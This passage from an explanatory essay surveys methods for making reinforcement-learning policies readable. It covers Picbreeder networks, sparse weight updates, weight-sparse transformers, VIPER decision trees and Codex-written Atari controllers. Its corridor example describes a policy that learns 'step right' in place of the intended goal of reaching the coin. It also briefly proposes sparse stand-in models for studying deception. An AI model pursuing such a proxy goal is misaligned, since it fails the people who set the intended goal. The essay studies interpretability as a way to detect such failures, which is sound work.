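If a network computes the function this way, changing k changes the slope on both sides. Another network could produce the same V with unrelated units for each side, and we would have to change several weights together to keep the V symmetric.

Having a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared first and a face-like shape later, whereas gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards fixed Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way. Those networks had more units and connections than the originals, even though evolution produced both.

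These results apply only partly to policies. Copying a picture isn't reinforcement learning, and the detailed comparison covers just three images. Policy search also has a fixed target, the return, so we shouldn't expect a policy to be tidy merely because an evolutionary method found it. People could choose among policies themselves, but judging a policy takes many episodes, whereas they can see everything a Picbreeder network does at a glance. The maze search that selected for novelty needed neither a fixed target nor human judges, so its networks would be worth checking for tidier representations.

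A tidy network would also have to survive further training. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on part of a picture, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and checked the rest of the face. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder network still drew a good skull, while the conventionally trained network's skull had deteriorated. Both networks did badly when trained to paint an X on one side of the face, a change that didn't fit the Picbreeder network's structure.

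Adding spare units to the Picbreeder network made it forget more, probably because gradient descent turned them into new features that did not use the existing structure. Large networks have many spare units. Lehman and Stanley also have no general method for producing tidy networks. They built some by hand, took others from Picbreeder, and trained new networks to imitate these.

### Reading only what training changed

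A language model is already hard to read before reinforcement learning begins, so a more modest aim is to read only what reinforcement learning changes. This looks promising because policy gradients seem to leave most weights nearly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

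Rounding explains at least part of this. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If an update would raise a weight from 1 to 1.003, the stored value stays at 1, because the next available number is about 1.008. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients are dense, and cites evidence that the sparsity disappears with a more precise format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only amplifies a real tendency of reinforcement learning to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to the strongest patterns in each matrix.

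Evolution strategies change a model's weights very differently from GRPO. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO. The table shows the models after the last task. The length of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.

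| | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the weights | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Weights changed by no more than 0.00001 | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Most of the evolution strategy's change is noise. As in neutral drift, the weights take a random walk in directions that don't affect the return. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the squared length of this walk is

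α²dT/N,

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the number of copies per step. For their settings (α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 400 steps and 30 copies), the formula gives a length of 173, which is almost exactly what they measured. The training did work, since 100 steps on Countdown raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, but anyone who looks through the changed weights for the cause will mostly find the random walk.

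The noise may also do harm. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, blamed such large, widespread changes for the forgetting that Ba and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. This result covers only one older ability in one small model. In their own runs, Ba and colleagues found that the improvement came from a small subset of the larger changes, so an engineer could discard most of the other changes and keep the gain.

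Even if training changed only a small fraction of the weights, the changes would be hard to interpret, because 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 350 million weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread over nearly all the weight matrices. Within each matrix, the changes had almost the highest possible rank, so they can't be exactly reduced to a few directions. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had an overlap of about 60% in the weights they changed, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of different models trained with reinforcement learning don't converge on shared directions.

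The effect of changing a weight also depends on the weights that stay the same. In the nine-parameter network that follows an instruction to take or avoid the coin, suppose training changes only the last number, from -4 to 4. The policy now steps right at least 98% of the time, regardless of the instruction or the coin's position. We can work that out because we know what the other eight numbers do. Although the change is as sparse as possible, we couldn't work out its effect on behavior from knowing only that the ninth parameter rose by 8.

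### Networks made mostly of zeros

Engineers can also make the whole network sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

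The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed parts of the network, fixing each one at its average activation, until they had the smallest circuit that still did the task well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

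Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting errors that nobody had seen before is better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label is.

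Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

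A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It examined Gao and colleagues' coding model and a model trained on simple stories, so it strengthens the case for sparse networks but does not extend it to much larger ones.

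Frontier models will probably never be sparse in this way, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model as a stand-in for an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type. They suggest building stand-ins for narrow but important areas, such as deception or goal-seeking.

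None of these models learned by reinforcement learning, but the corridor example illustrates how sparsity could make a policy easier to read. If we allow only one nonzero parameter, the search can't end at (2, 2), the policy with no consistent destination, but it can still end at either (4, 0) or (0, 4). We could easily tell which of the two we had, but sparsity wouldn't make the search more likely to find the one that goes to the coin.

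### Copying a policy into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. It has no slope for a search to follow, so it is hard to train directly. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which first trains a network and then copies its behaviour into a tree:

1. The network plays some episodes, and the program records each situation and the network's action.
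2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays, and the program records what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these records to the earlier ones, fits a new tree, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The third step matters because a small mistake by the tree can lead to a state that the network never reaches and the original records don't cover.

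VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm, which it measures as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. If the ball in Pong is far away and the network's value estimates for the actions range from 0.88 to 0.90, the weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the estimates range from -0.80 to 0.90, the weight is 1.70, or 85 times as much. The tree can therefore stay small, because it doesn't have to reproduce choices that hardly matter accurately.

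The trees performed as well as the networks on a version of Pong and on balancing a pole. They were also simple enough for Bastani and colleagues to prove facts about their behavior, including that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong. However, their Pong tree received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers. If a network has to extract those positions from the screen, that network is still hard to read.

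A tree is also only as informative as the situations used to fit it. In the corridor, with the coin always on the right, VIPER would turn both (4, 0) and (0, 4) into the same tree, which has no questions and always steps right. That tree would be a misleading explanation of (4, 0). Anyone who replaces the network with the tree at least knows exactly what the tree will do, but it will miss a coin on the left.

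Programmatic reinforcement learning extends the search to richer programs. In another 2018 study, Abhinav Verma and colleagues used a method in which the designer specifies a small programming language that includes "if", arithmetic and standard control formulas. They trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved similarly. The network guided the search because there were too many possible programs to try blindly. The resulting programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred better to new tracks. The search can only find programs that the designer's language can express, so the designer is responsible for much of their readability.

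### Controllers written by a coding agent

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) replaced the specialised search with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex wrote a controller, ran it, reviewed the logs and videos, and edited the code, without training a neural network.

In Breakout, an early version of the program predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. It scored 387, then kept returning the ball along a path that hit no more bricks. Codex added a rule to aim off-centre if the program hasn't scored for a long time, and the score rose to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and further adjustments raised it to 864, the maximum.

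The rule against loops uses the time since the last reward, so someone who reads Codex's program can see that returning the ball isn't enough and that the player should change what it does when the points stop. They couldn't learn this from Astra's Breakout weights, which ignored the bricks. The logs also record which failure led to each rule, and ordinary training leaves such reasons out of the weights.

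Weng then ran Codex without supervision on 57 Atari games, three times for each of two kinds of input. On a scale where 1 is human level, the median score with screen images was 0.81 after about 9.7 million steps of play. Two implementations of PPO reached about 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million. Codex's programs did much better than PPO early on, but Weng didn't count the computation used to write them. Codex had probably also been trained on a lot of text about these games, whereas PPO started from scratch.

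Some tasks don't suit this approach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves, the best program scored 400 points by playing back 86 fixed groups of actions. We can read each group, but we can't tell from the list why the program takes that route, and the program can't recover if something goes wrong. Weng also can't imagine a program recognising everyday objects in photographs without a neural network.

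### When does a program stop being readable?

A policy can be written in Python and still be hard to read. A neural network is also a program, made up of a few lines of arithmetic and a very long list of numbers. In a lookup table with 10^30 entries, each line would be readable, but the table would be too long to explain how the policy behaves.

Weng proposes measuring coupling complexity, the number of interdependent rules, states and tests someone has to keep in mind to make a change. By this measure, 500 lines in well-separated parts can be easier to handle than 80 lines that all affect one another. Programs tend to get worse as they grow, because each new rule fixes one failure and may cause another. Codex therefore had to simplify its Atari programs after every new best score and check that they still worked.

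However, Weng is concerned with what a coding agent can maintain, and an agent may be able to maintain a program long after people can no longer follow it. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions allow about a million combinations. A practical test is to have someone read a rule, predict what will happen without it, and then delete it to check the prediction. Codex's Breakout program passes this test for its rule against loops, which alone accounts for the difference between 387 and 507 points. Without such a test, a reader relies on the agent's variable names, which may no longer describe what the code does.

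### A separate place for the goal

Codex's best controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, adds a planner to a rhythmic gait. At each timestep, the planner tries dozens of small corrections to the gait in a physics simulator, scores where each would lead a few timesteps later, and applies the first action of the best one. The scoring formula explicitly represents a goal, because changing it changes which correction the planner picks. But its influence is limited, since the planner can make only small corrections to a gait that Codex tuned for walking forwards. If we rewrote the formula to reward walking backwards, the robot might still walk forwards, but less well.

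Ant's planner uses a simulator that people wrote. In most real settings the agent has to learn its model, and then we can inspect much less of the planning. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2020, plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. We can list the moves it evaluates, the rewards it predicts and the line of play it ranks highest. But MuZero represents each future position as a list of activations learned only for predicting rewards, values and good moves, so they need not correspond to a board that a person could recognise.

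Dreamer, another system with a learned model, can turn its predicted states back into pictures. But it uses the model to train a policy network, and during play that network picks the actions without planning.

The value function is a bigger obstacle to reading the goal. A planner can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so it adds an estimate of everything that comes later. With five steps, the score of a plan is

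r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V,

where the r's are the predicted rewards and V is the estimated value of the situation after the fifth step. If every step earns 1 indefinitely and γ is 0.99, V is 100. The five visible rewards then contribute 4.9 to the score and the value term contributes 95.1. A reader can check the reward predictions one by one and still have no explanation for 95% of the score. For the same reason, if the designer changes the reward but keeps the old value function, most of the score still reflects the old goal.

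A reward module learned from experience has the same ambiguity as the corridor policies, since "reach the coin" and "step right" fit the training data equally well. Putting the goal in its own module makes it easier to find and test, but doesn't make the search more likely to learn the intended goal. For example, we can check what reward the module predicts with the coin on the left without running the policy.

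Designers who write the reward themselves avoid this ambiguity, but they need a model whose states they can refer to. A rule such as "1 if the agent is on the coin's square" is useless if no identifiable part of the model represents the coin. Researchers have therefore started using language models to write the rules of a game as ordinary code, which a planner can use as its model. This makes both the predicted positions and the goal readable, as long as the agent's world is simple enough to describe in code.
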